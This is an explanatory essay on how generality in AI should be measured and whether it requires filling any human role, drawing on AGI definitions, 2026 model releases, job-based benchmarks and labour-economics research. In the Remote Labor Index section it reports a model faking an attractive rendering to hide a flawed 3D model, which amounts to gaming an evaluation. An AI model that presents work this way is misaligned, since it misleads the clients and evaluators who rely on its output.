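# Does general intelligence require the ability to fill any human role, and how should generality be measured?

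## What "general" means, and why human roles came into it

General intelligence is the ability to deal competently with many kinds of problems, including kinds for which an agent has no built-in solution. Humans are the standard example. Spiders spin webs and beavers build dams by instinct, but people learn to make nets and dams, keep accounts, argue in court and calculate orbits. A machine with that breadth is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers contrast it with programs that only play chess or only filter spam.

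General intelligence has no agreed definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) collects some twenty definitions of AGI and related ideas. Some concern having a mind, and others concern how quickly a system learns new skills. Several say that a machine is generally intelligent when it can do the jobs that people do. Humans are supposed to be the model of general intelligence, yet no human could meet this last standard, since a surgeon, for example, cannot stand in for a pilot.

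### Tasks, roles and reach

A task is one piece of work with a result that someone can judge, such as drafting a contract clause. A role is a whole job. The company lawyer who drafts the clause also decides whether the company needs it, notices that it conflicts with a promise to another customer, chooses when to give way in the negotiation, and is accountable if the deal goes wrong. An agent could do well at every task on a list and still do badly in the role, because the list leaves out the judgement that connects the tasks. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese account of the AGI dispute, gives a small example of an AI system that ran a shop in San Francisco on its own. Although paying rent and answering a leave request are easy tasks, the system fell behind with the rent, approved leave without question, and lost $62,000 in the first four months.

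Substitutability is one agent's ability to take over another's role without performing worse. A pilot is a close substitute for another pilot qualified on the same aircraft, but no substitute for a surgeon. A role test is any criterion under which a system is generally intelligent only if it can fill all or most human roles.

Generality is the range of different kinds of task an agent can do competently. A handyman who can hang a door, clear a drain and rewire a lamp is fairly general, even if a specialist would do each job better. Capability is the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do. A concert violinist is highly capable within one line of work. Generality and capability can vary independently. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes pocket calculators as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. Two of the definitions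 that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reproduce, one from José Hernández-Orallo's group and one from Meredith Ringel Morris's group at Google DeepMind, also separate breadth from level of performance.

Universality is competence at every possible task. A universal locksmith could open any possible lock, including one with a combination of a thousand random digits. No finite agent is universal, so "general" has to mean something less if it is to apply to anything. People disagree about how much less, and about which tasks or roles should count.

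### The first definition of AGI

The requirement to fill human roles is as old as the term "artificial general intelligence". The earliest known use of the term is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud was then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, and he presented the paper at a conference on molecular nanotechnology, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution*. He was writing about war, and feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI, separately or together, would set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control.

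Gubrud's definition has three parts. The systems must be at least as complex and as fast as a human brain, they must be able to learn general knowledge and reason with it, and they must be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include managing a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The systems need not be conscious, or have any other competence that their application does not strictly require.

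The third part makes sense in light of the argument around it. Gubrud held that people, not materials or technology, set the scale of industrial production and military operations. People get tired, go home, make mistakes, and resist being herded into senseless wars. Computers had already replaced brains in many lines of work, but there had never been "a general replacement for the human brain". With such a replacement, a military economy could run itself, and its operators could copy the machines without educating each one for twenty years.

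Gubrud was describing a technology that could replace the human workforce, so it is reasonable to ask whether it could fill every role. If even one essential job still needs a person, human labor still limits production. Whether any one person could do all the jobs is irrelevant to that purpose, and Gubrud did not discuss it. The problem arises when later readers use the same standard to define general intelligence, and therefore to define what each worker is supposed to have.

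Gubrud's wording is also ambiguous on two points, and much of the later argument depends on them. He wrote of "systems" in the plural, so it is unclear whether one machine must be able to both run the mine and fly the aeroplane, or whether differently prepared machines of the same design would do. And since the systems can acquire knowledge, they might learn a job before filling it.

The term also had a second origin, unrelated to jobs. In 2001, according to Huxiu, a group of researchers was planning a book about machines with the full range of human intelligence. They wanted a name other than "artificial intelligence", which had become a label for almost any clever program. They rejected "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" because the book was about machines with general abilities, and the group settled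 on the name in 2002. They didn't learn of Gubrud's paper until around 2005.

In this second usage, "general" is the opposite of "narrow". Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of that research community, later described an AGI as a system with "a general scope" that is good at generalising across goals and contexts. His definition includes no reference to employment or human performance. He told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

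The idea of replacement nonetheless persisted. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described machines general enough to substitute for humans in every area. This is a lower standard than superintelligence, which Bostrom defined, in a passage quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A machine only has to match a worker to substitute for them, but a machine that matched every worker would have a wider range of abilities than any individual. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson also tied the goal to paid human tasks in 2005, and OpenAI's Charter tied it to economically valuable human work in 2018.

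### Three claims that cannot all be true

The puzzle can be set out as three claims, each of which looks plausible taken alone:

1. Humans are generally intelligent.
2. An agent is generally intelligent only if it can take over arbitrary roles.
3. No human can take over arbitrary roles.

The second and third claims together imply that no human is generally intelligent, which contradicts the first. Any two of the claims are consistent with each other, so a person who accepts two of them has to reject the other or change its meaning.

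Softening the second claim from "arbitrary roles" to "most roles" does not help much, because nobody is ready to start work tomorrow in most occupations. Humans collectively do fill every role, but a role test examines one system at a time, and the fair comparison is with one person. If a population may pool its members' abilities, so may a collection of narrow programs, and the word "general" no longer marks the contrast that Legg and his colleagues wanted it to mark.

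There are three main replies. The first is to drop the requirement, on the grounds that a single person already has general intelligence and that taking over every role is a further, much stronger achievement. The second is to keep the requirement and deny that humans are general, classing them as specialists with an unusually wide range. The third, the learning criterion, is to require the ability to learn a role, given stated time and help, instead of present mastery.

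The word "can" is ambiguous, and the learning criterion takes it to mean "can learn to" rather than "can do now". A newly qualified doctor cannot fly an airliner now, but she might pass flight training if she took it. Machine-learning research has the same ambiguity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found eight different notions of generality in the field, including the capability to be trained for any task and the ability to perform many predefined tasks. A system might do well on one of these two and badly on the other. If "can" means "can learn to", the third claim is no longer obvious, because it depends on how much people can learn in a working life.

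### The declarations of September 2026

The reply one accepts affects whether actual machines count as generally intelligent, as the events of September 2026 showed. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can work directly inside other software and do long stretches of professional work. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

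He did not say which definition. According to Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he acknowledged at the same briefing that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied, in Huxiu's account, that AGI no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level concept. The agreement once contained a clause that would be triggered by the arrival of AGI, but a fixed term has since replaced it.

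Brockman was a little more forthcoming in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it had not happened that way. He expected to cross "most people's AGI threshold" somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one. When the interviewer suggested that AGI has something to do with learning, Brockman answered that the real question was whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. This is close to the learning criterion, but he proposed no test for it.

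Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was blunter. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X on Sunday 6 September, crediting Astra, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He had made a similar claim in March, but in answer to a specific question. Fortune (2026) reported that the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. This is an eccentric test that most people would fail, but it is at least clear what would count as passing. On an earnings call for the quarter ending in August, according to TechSpot, Huang called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, a claim that is hard to make sense of if generality means breadth.

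Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and a persistent critic of such claims, objected that "declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The AGI Society, which is linked to the field's research conference and journal, made the same complaint in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, published on 10 September 2026. The paper finds that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, then compares Astra's known results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades.

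The tests vary widely. Alan Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. In the Lovelace test, it must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. To pass Steve Wozniak's coffee test, it must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which requires a body. The list also includes Nilsson's employment test, psychometric tests, video games, robot control and driving. Another entry is a set of ten tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who specified in advance that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

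For Astra itself the AGI Society could draw on results in reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The scores are uneven:

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
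| AutomationBench | Automating workflows with several steps | 41.4% |

These are all success rates on tasks. They are evidence about capability in each area and, taken together, about generality. They are weaker evidence about roles, because a score on office tasks does not measure how well the model would do an office job for a year while dealing with the consequences of its work.

The comparison did establish that Astra had no direct results for several dimensions on researchers' lists. The entries for the imitation game and the Lovelace test rest on evidence from earlier GPT models. The comparison also separated Astra's achievements from those of related models. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI had disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a more capable internal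 model generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and check it. The AGI Society pointed out that capabilities demonstrated across several systems do not necessarily all belong to any one of them.

The comparison could not establish whether Astra is an AGI. The society itself stated that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests adaptation to unfamiliar environments, but its makers warned that mastering it would not prove AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh went further in Information Age, suggesting that there will probably never be a single test because of the "G". Adding more tests does not solve this problem, because somebody still has to define AGI by deciding which tests count and how many a system must pass.

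People can agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they define it differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", which puts its arrival years before Astra. On that view the coffee test is irrelevant, but failing it would rule out AGI for someone who requires a machine that can take over any job, including domestic work.

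The society's table lists each test, what it evaluates and Astra's result, but it has no column for a person's result. An ordinary adult can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen but would solve almost none of the problems in FrontierMath. If gaps like that count against Astra's generality, we need a reason why they don't count against the adult's.

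## The role test: generality as the ability to take over any job

The best-known role test comes from Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research. In a 2005 paper, quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and researchers can measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. His examples, taken from a list of American job classifications, include maid, financial examiner, roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, geographer, small engine repairer and marriage counsellor.

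He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and replied that they should ask themselves what human-level AI means: "After all, humans do all of those things." Humans do all of them collectively. A geographer could probably also wash dishes, proofread a brochure and mind a reception desk, but few geographers could counsel a couple or repair a small engine.

Later versions of the test often leave out two details of Nilsson's proposal. First, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) points out that he initially required programs to do the jobs, but later required only the capability to automate them. He expected many current jobs to disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips had, and a machine should not fail the test because a job it could do no longer exists. Second, he argued for building general-purpose, "educable" systems that could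 learn any of the thousands of jobs humans do, rather than a special-purpose system for each job.

The teaching matters because a large enough collection of narrow programs could pass a test that only counted jobs. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow algorithms and is superhuman at a few tasks but terrible at most. If its builders added a program for every job on Nilsson's list, its score would rise to 100%. It still couldn't do a new job, whereas an educable system could be taught to do it.

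### How to run a role test

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the other famous version of the role test, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition resembles Nilsson's test, but the two differ when applied.

The tester starts with a list of roles. Nilsson used official job classifications, so his list includes cleaning and roofing. The Charter refers only to "work", so the tester must decide what counts as economically valuable. In practice many testers start from occupations but end up measuring something else. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* describes how the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis built six industry indices in July 2026. The firm took job tasks from O*NET, the US system of occupational classification, and derived skills from them, such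 as financial modelling and contract analysis. It then assembled benchmarks for each industry and weighted them by how often the industry uses each skill. The resulting score measures a set of skills, such as those used in accounting, rather than the ability to fill an accountant's role.

Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort they are allowed. The average adult would do paralegal work badly, so beating the average adult at it proves little. If the question is whether a machine can replace workers, it makes sense to compare the machine with someone who already holds the job. But the comparison then uses a different person for each job, and the machine has to meet a combined standard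 that none of those people would meet.

Nilsson and OpenAI differ most on how well a machine must perform. Nilsson asked only for acceptable performance, so a machine that works exactly as well as a typical paralegal would fill the role. The same machine would fail under OpenAI's Charter, which requires it to outperform humans. If that means outperforming the median paralegal, about half of working paralegals would fail too.

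Scoring rules also affect how capable a model appears. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test made of legal assignments, one serious factual error, such as a made-up citation, can reduce the main score to zero, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, passed 15% of these assignments but scored 78.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which gives partial credit, according to Tabletowo's Polish report *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*. The tests contain different work, so the scoring rule explains only part of the gap. Still, a law firm would care much more about the stricter test, because an error in a mostly correct brief can lose the case.

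The tester must also decide how much money and human help the system may use. The Charter's "highly autonomous" rules out close supervision, while Nilsson's definition sets no limit. This choice can determine whether a system passes, as one of OpenAI's own milestones shows. In September 2026 the company announced that it had achieved an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), this is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities and assess the results. Human interns work this way too, but a system that needed this much direction could not fill the role of research director. A fair test therefore allows whatever help a person in the role normally gets.

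Finally the tester counts. Let each role *i* have a weight *wᵢ*, with the weights adding up to 1, and let *pᵢ* be 1 if the system reaches the bar within the allowed cost and supervision, and 0 if it does not. The share of roles filled is then

*w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ*

Nilsson's "fraction of these jobs" gives every job the same weight. Suppose a small town employs 10 receptionists, 2 proofreaders, 8 roofer's helpers and 30 home health aides, and a system can do the reception and the proofreading. It can do two of the four jobs (50%) but fill only 12 of the 50 positions (24%). Weighting by wages would give a third figure. "Most economically valuable work" suggests weighting by value, but the Charter gives no formula.

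MIRI sketches a practical version of the test. The tester would draw up a standard list of important jobs and use a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. MIRI calls this a bit unfair, since probably no single human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs, though unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they had a whole lifetime to train for each skill. Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, warns of another weakness, which is that human tests are designed on the assumption that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. An examiner who watches a person park neatly can assume that the person also knows what a ball rolling into the road may mean, but would have to check this with a machine.

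### Why test whole jobs at all

The argument for testing AI on whole jobs is that benchmarks keep overstating what systems can do at work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons. Designers often calibrate a benchmark against earlier AI systems instead of people, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test, as schools coach pupils for the SAT. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks are also too optimistic, because mechanical scoring selects for clear-cut tasks. Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google that show AI coping with much shorter pieces of messy real work than the forecasts imply.

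A job is harder to train for than a test. The worker has no marking scheme, many of the relevant facts are known only to other people, and a bad decision may cause no trouble for months. The AI running the San Francisco shop could answer any individual leave request, but it did not take into account how approving all of them would affect the shop.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology, August 2026) describes an experiment that resembles a job more than most tests do. The researchers gave leading AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing credit, and six days. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within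 a day and finished with over half the credit unspent. When their own automated reviews contained good objections, the agents added caveats and carried on.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have favoured their own approach. Even so, a test made of short, checkable tasks would miss failures of this kind, because an agent cannot show poor judgement about when to change direction if someone else has already chosen the direction.

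Whole jobs also matter to employers and governments. Am I Stronger Yet?'s *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that the key question about AI has shifted from whether it can think to whether it can "hold down a job". An employer deciding whether to advertise a post needs to know whether a system could do all of the work, including the parts missing from the job description. A government planning for unemployment needs to know how many posts AI could fill. Astra's score of 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems doesn't help much with either question.

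Testing a system in a real job is slow. Finding out whether it can run a department for a year takes a year, and by then its developer will have replaced it several times. So researchers have tried to test pieces of work that are large enough to resemble a job but small enough to grade.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, compares models with human professionals on work from 44 occupations in nine economic sectors. The occupations include software developers, lawyers, registered nurses and mechanical engineers. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* describes tasks such as answering a dissatisfied customer who wants to return something, laying out the tables for a spring vendor fair, and checking purchase orders for inconsistent prices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate against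 industry experts, at 47.6%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 38.8%.

Those figures are now historical, as OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, from longer workflows in real consulting, finance and design projects. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads the models OpenAI tested and scores 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. That difference measures the improvement between two models, but not how much of a consultant's work either can do.

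GDPval covers a wide range of occupations, so it is decent evidence of generality, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model can fill a whole role. A model may do a registered nurse's writing as well as she does, but it couldn't replace her, because writing is only part of her job.

The Remote Labor Index uses larger units of work. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built it from 240 complete freelance projects, collected from 358 verified freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications, and the median one took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains that the agent receives the client's brief and the necessary files, and has to produce everything the client ordered. Human evaluators then compare the result with the professional's work. The main measure is the automation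 rate, the percentage of projects in which evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

Another measure, cost savings, treats a failed project as infinitely expensive, so the project counts as saving nothing. This rule makes sense for a client who can't use a mostly finished floor plan.

Scores have risen very fast:

| Date | Leading system | Automation rate |
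|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) described the launch results as "near the floor". The latest figures, from Anthropic's published comparisons as reported by Hinchcliffe (2026) in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, are about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

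Better models explain only part of the rise, because the testing conditions also changed. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July round, the testers paired each worker agent with a second agent that played a demanding client. The second agent opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the money ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, three quarters of the median human price, while the other models had $50. With a $5 limit, the same model might get a very different score.

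The July round also showed why people still have to do the marking. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that AI judges ranked the new models in the right order but overrated them, giving GPT-5.5 almost three times its true score. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive rendering, while its 3D model was flawed. Only a judge who opened the 3D model in the proper software and inspected the geometry would have caught this. Complete projects can still be gamed, though less easily than quizzes.

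The 41.3% automation rate covers only certain kinds of freelance projects, so it does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs, or even of freelance jobs. Scale Labs drew the projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and left out physical labor, work that needs long-term evaluation, and work that involves dealing directly with the client. These exclusions are reasonable for a benchmark, but they leave out much of a freelancer's job, such as finding clients, working out what they really want, and talking them out of bad ideas.

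### From tasks to a role

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on a single occupation, that of the company's own researchers. In October 2026, coding agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of task, from 79% for tasks that involved monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

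Suppose a role consists of one task of each of these three types. The average success rate is 46%, which happens to match the headline figure. But if the role requires all three tasks, and success at each is independent of the others, an agent's chance of completing them all without help is 0.79 × 0.35 × 0.25, or about 7%. In real work the rate can be higher, because agents can try again and colleagues catch mistakes, or lower, because an unnoticed error at one stage spoils the next. In either case, we can't infer the success rate for the role from the average for its tasks.

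The tasks in OpenAI's figures are also the ones that researchers chose to hand over. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that changes in what people delegate may explain part of the improvement. The figures exclude work that the researchers kept for themselves, including some of the most important. The researchers credited people with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with the coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. The division of work between researchers and agents is shifting, but in October people still did part of the researcher's job.

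A human researcher's success rates would be uneven too. Someone who is excellent at designing experiments may write bad serving code, and a sensible manager gives that job to someone else. The spread from 25% to 79% shows that an occupation is a mixture of quite different kinds of work, and that a single verdict of "filled" or "not filled" loses most of the information. It does not show that agents lack generality while researchers have it.

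Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of people. Hong and colleagues found in October 2026 that the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the group's marking scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the next round, which included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. Although 65% is a passing mark on an exam, an employee who gets about a third of each assignment wrong leaves a colleague to find and fix the errors, and finding them can take longer than fixing them.

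AI researchers seem to expect machines to be able to do every task decades before they can do every occupation. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, cited by Aguilera Briones, respondents put even odds on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For the full automation of labor, which applies the same standard to every occupation, they put even odds on 2116. Respondents were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption, so the gap should not reflect delays caused by regulators or customers.

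Taken literally, the two answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations are made of tasks, and "every task" should include long ones, such as running a legal department for months, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation, or very nearly. One explanation is that people take "task" to mean something short and separate, such as drafting a clause, and "occupation" to include everything that surrounds it. If so, the 69 years between the dates roughly measure how much the respondents thought a list of tasks leaves out. Another explanation is that forecasts this distant are very sensitive to wording.

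The respondents gave these dates before any of the models in this section existed, and the estimates were unstable even then. The same team's previous survey had produced 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the estimates fell by 13 and 48 years in about a year. The gap between the answers to the two questions appeared in both surveys, and it is more informative than either date.

### Being able to do a job and getting it

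Critics of the role test object that economic value is not a property of minds. Before electronic calculators, firms paid clerks to add up columns of figures. Calculators made that skill almost worthless, even though the clerks could add as well as before. AI may do the same on a larger scale. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that it will reshape the value of human expertise and not simply eliminate jobs. This is a problem for the Charter's definition, because a system that makes some kind of work very cheap may remove it from the "economically valuable work" on which the system is judged.

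Defenders can reply that value is only there to keep silly tasks off the list, and that a tester can fix wages at the level of a chosen year, much as statisticians fix a basket of goods to measure inflation. Fixing wages does solve the problem of shifting prices, but value still doesn't measure breadth. If tasks are weighted by wages, a system that could only do investment banking might outscore a plainly more general one that could clean houses, guard a warehouse, mend engines and look after the elderly.

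Another objection is that employers choose between people and machines for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as price, the law, whether customers will accept a machine, and the cost of checking its work. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) models ability and adoption separately. The share of work that AI of capability *A* could do is *q(A) = 1 − e^(−βA)*, which rises quickly at first, then more slowly as it approaches 100%. The cost of replacing one unit of labor, *m(A) = m₀e^(−γA)*, falls as capability grows. Adoption moves gradually towards the share of work AI could do, and firms have a reason to speed it up only when the replacement cost has fallen to the wage.

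Invented numbers show how large the gap can be between the work AI could do and the work employers would use it for. Suppose *β* and *γ* are both 1, the wage is 10 and *m₀* is 40. At a capability of 1, AI could do 63% of the work, but each unit would cost 14.7, so an employer minimizing costs would keep the staff. The cost falls to 10 only at a capability of about 1.39, when AI could already do 75% of the work. Until then, anyone judging AI by the number of workers it had replaced would think it weak, which is why that count is a poor measure of ability. Song's formula assumes that the share of work AI could do approaches 100%, so the model is not evidence that machines will ever be able to do all work.

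Nilsson's revised test already allows for this, since it requires only the capability to automate a job. People need the same allowance, because a surgeon who moves abroad may have to wait years for a licence even though she can already do the work.

Responsibility is harder to set aside. Part of a company lawyer's role is to answer for her advice, and a client can sue her or have her struck off. If that counts as part of the role, no machine can fill it until the law changes, however good its advice, and the role test partly measures the legal system. Leaving this responsibility out gives a cleaner measure of ability but loses some of the long-run accountability that made whole jobs attractive as tests. I think a defender of the role test has to leave it out when measuring generality, and test whether a system behaves responsibly over a long period without requiring that anyone can sue it.

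The list of jobs also keeps changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting, that clients are combining tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. Davis makes the more general point that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people used to do in it. Online booking took away much of the travel agent's work, but a booking website doesn't work the way an agent with a desk and brochures did. It would be odd to say that the website had filled the agent's role, and even odder to count it as a step towards general intelligence.

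The obvious defence is to freeze the list at a certain date, as with wages. This makes scores comparable from year to year, but it also means testing machines on more and more obsolete jobs and gives developers time to prepare for each one. New jobs might make a better test. A job that appeared last month doesn't have a textbook, past exam papers or thousands of worked examples for a model to train on, so a system needs something more general than preparation to take it up. Human applicants won't have done the job before either, and their employer will expect to train them.

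## How far people can replace one another at work

How much training a new worker needs depends partly on how much people differ to begin with. Adam Smith thought they start out much alike. In "Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour", a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776, full text at Econlib), he compares a philosopher with a street porter. Smith wrote that the two were perhaps very similar for their first six or eight years, when neither their parents nor their playfellows could see any remarkable difference. In his account, they then entered different occupations, and their talents gradually diverged until the philosopher was too vain to admit any resemblance.

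Adam Smith held that differences in talent are mostly the effect, rather than the cause, of the division of labour, in which people specialise in different work and trade what they produce. He thought that a philosopher is by nature not half as different from a porter as a mastiff is from a greyhound.

In Adam Smith's account of how specialisation begins, one member of a tribe of hunters makes bows more deftly than the others, and finds that he gets more venison by trading bows than by hunting. Some difference in skill therefore comes before specialisation, though it may be small, and Smith didn't claim that people are identical at birth. Edwin Cannan, who edited *The Wealth of Nations*, objected in a note that Smith partly ignored and partly denied the benefit of giving people work that suits their age, sex, size or strength. Strength matters for a street porter, for example, because the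 job involves carrying heavy loads.

If Smith was right, a surgeon cannot stand in for a pilot because the two have spent the last twenty years doing different work. With a different upbringing, either could have done the other's job, so their inability to swap is not evidence that either lacks general intelligence. Even if Smith was right about six-year-olds, forty-year-olds might no longer be able to switch. If he was wrong, some people could never do some jobs, whatever their education, and a test that required filling any role would demand something no person could achieve through training.

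Smith's evidence was weak, because talents that parents cannot see in a small child may still appear later. Labour economists can't settle the question either, because they mostly observe adults who have already specialised. But they have measured how far those adults can move between occupations and what they lose by moving.

### What a worker takes to the next job

Economists call a worker's productive skills and knowledge human capital. General human capital, such as literacy, is useful in every job. Specific human capital is useful only in one firm or one occupation. A clerk who has mastered a filing system that only her employer uses can't apply that knowledge anywhere else. A pilot can use his knowledge of landing procedures at another airline, but not in another occupation such as surgery.

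Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, a draft of an article published in 2010, proposed a category between general human capital, which workers keep in any occupation, and occupation-specific human capital, which they lose when they change occupations. Workers keep more of this task-specific human capital when the new occupation involves more of the same tasks. A carpenter, for example, keeps more of his skill if he becomes a cabinet maker than if he becomes a baker. In their simplest model, every occupation is a mixture of analytical and manual tasks. Someone who moves from a job that is 75% analytical to one that is 50% analytical keeps 75% of the acquired task skill, because the two mixtures differ by 25 percentage points.

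To measure real occupations, they used four waves of a German survey, taken between 1979 and the late 1990s, with about 30,000 employees in each. Respondents reported which of nineteen tasks they did at work, such as repairing, bookkeeping, teaching or selling. The analysis covered men in 64 occupations. For each occupation the researchers calculated the share of workers who did each task, which gives a list of nineteen numbers. If *aⱼ* and *bⱼ* are the shares doing task *j* in two occupations, the distance between them is

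*d(a, b) = 1 − Σaⱼbⱼ / √(Σaⱼ² × Σbⱼ²)*

The distance is 0 if the two occupations combine tasks in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no tasks in common. For example, 91% of teachers teach or train others, and 2% manufacture or install things. 88% of bakers manufacture or install things, but 34% also train people, presumably apprentices, and 30% organise work or manage staff. Applying the formula to the paper's overall shares for all nineteen tasks gives a distance of about 0.52 between teachers and bakers. The closest two occupations were paper processing and printing, at 0.002, and the furthest apart were banking and unskilled construction work, at 0.939.

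The measure records only whether a worker does each of nineteen tasks, not how difficult the work is. Setting bones and changing dressings, for example, both count as nursing or treating others. Two occupations can therefore be close on this scale even though one takes ten more years to learn.

Gathmann and Schönberg used social security records to follow more than 100,000 male West German workers from 1975 to 2001. They compared the moves these men made between occupations with the moves expected if each man who changed occupation had picked his new one at random, with the chance of picking an occupation proportional to its size.

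| Distance of move | Actual moves | Random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.047 | 0.083 |
| Median | 0.381 | 0.507 |
| Mean | 0.409 | 0.466 |
| 90th percentile | 0.682 | 0.776 |

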